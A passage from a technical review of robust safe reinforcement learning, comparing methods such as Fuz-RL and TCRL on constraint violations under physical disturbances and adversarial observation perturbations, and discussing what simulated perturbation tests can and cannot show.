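Across the 36 combinations of learner, task and disturbance, Fuz-RL had fewer violations than the original learner in 29, as many in five and more in two. It had a higher return in 31. The pattern is consistent, although many of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. RAMU had fewer violations in three of the four tasks above but a lower return. With PPOL as the base, none of the methods made the quadrotor safe when it followed a path under changed physics, since a violation rate of 0.38 is still high.

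In a simulated power grid with ten generators, Fuz-RL reduced the violation rate from 0.52 to 0.47 when generator parameters drifted by up to 10 percent. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly to states with many dimensions.

### An adversary that changes the observations

In all the problems so far, the uncertainty affects what happens next. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, consider an adversary that changes what the agent observes. The robot may really be one metre from an obstacle while its sensors report two. The transition model stays the same, but the policy acts on the wrong state. TCRL estimates the worst-case cost with

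$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s',\pi)}Q_c(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\Omega(s',\pi)$ contains every action the policy might take in $s'$ if its observation were off by a limited amount. For a neural policy, the algorithm computes bounds on these actions.

The contraction argument carries over because the update still takes a worst case over choices that are independent between states. For a fixed policy, an action forced by a false observation has the same effect as a changed transition model and a changed cost. But this set of possible models depends on the policy. A policy that responds little to small changes in observation leaves the adversary few choices, so training can shrink this uncertainty, whereas it can't reduce uncertainty about physical conditions such as how slippery a floor is. A policy that ignores its observations is immune to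 this adversary but may still fall on a different floor. Results against false observations are therefore not evidence of robustness to model error.

TCRL's name refers to temporally coupled attacks, in which the false observation changes by a limited amount from one step to the next and that limit grows over time. The cost update doesn't use this coupling and allows any error within the bound at every step, much as a rectangular set leaves out links between states. The printed training loss takes a minimum over $\Omega$ where the update takes a maximum. This is presumably a misprint, since a minimum would estimate the best-case cost.

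TCRL protects the reward by limiting how strongly successive rewards are correlated and how quickly the entropy of their distribution changes. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker could otherwise learn from past rewards. They tested TCRL with a ball and a car, each on a circular course and a straight run, using ten seeds and 50 episodes. They mainly compared it with a learner trained against an existing attack that maximises cost. The table gives the average costs.

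| Task | Max-cost attack: trained against it | Max-cost attack: TCRL | Coupled attack: trained on max-cost | Coupled attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 8.58 | 15.56 | 25.32 | 3.84 |
| Ball, run | 4.58 | 6.62 | 29.32 | 1.56 |
| Car, circle | 2.74 | 7.58 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Car, run | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Each learner did better against the attack it was built for. A learner without protection had costs between 2.7 and 241.5 under the coupled attack, so TCRL does help against it. Removing TCRL's cost estimate raised the cost in all four tasks, for instance from 1.56 to 27.60 in the ball's straight run. Removing its two reward constraints lowered the return in all four tasks, but also cut the cost to zero in two of them.

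### What simulated perturbations can show

Xu and colleagues call their coupled attack the worst case, but in every task they tested, the older max-cost attack led to a higher cost for TCRL. The coupled attack was meant to lower the return and raise the cost, with less weight on the cost. But TCRL's return rose in all four tasks (from 760 to 900 in the car's straight run), while its cost rose by less than 4, so the attacker would have done better by leaving the observations alone.

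The highest cost found by testing any set of perturbations is a lower bound on the worst-case cost, and a better attacker may find a higher one. Random perturbations give even less information about the worst case. If 300 independent random draws cause no violation, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such draws would, but the worst model may lie in that 1 percent. An attacker trained against the finished policy is a harder test if its training succeeds. In small tasks, exact robust evaluation gives the true worst case, so a designer could use those tasks to check how close an attacker gets to it.

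The researchers also chose the perturbations themselves, and often tested with the same kind they had used in training. The peak-cost learner was trained and tested with changes in gravity, and RCAC with noise in the next state. Such tests show that training with a disturbance helps against that disturbance, but not what happens when the simulator is wrong in a way that nobody anticipated. The results are also hard to compare. Ganguly and colleagues, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues and Wan and colleagues all balance a pole on a cart, but with different constraints and disturbances.

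The experiments with RCAC, RCPO, peak costs, Fuz-RL and TCRL all took place in simulation. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues leave more complex real-world systems to future work, as do Xu and colleagues in the three-page version of their paper for the AAMAS conference. A trial on a physical robot would cover only one transition model, but it would include friction, delays and sensor errors that the researchers had not chosen.
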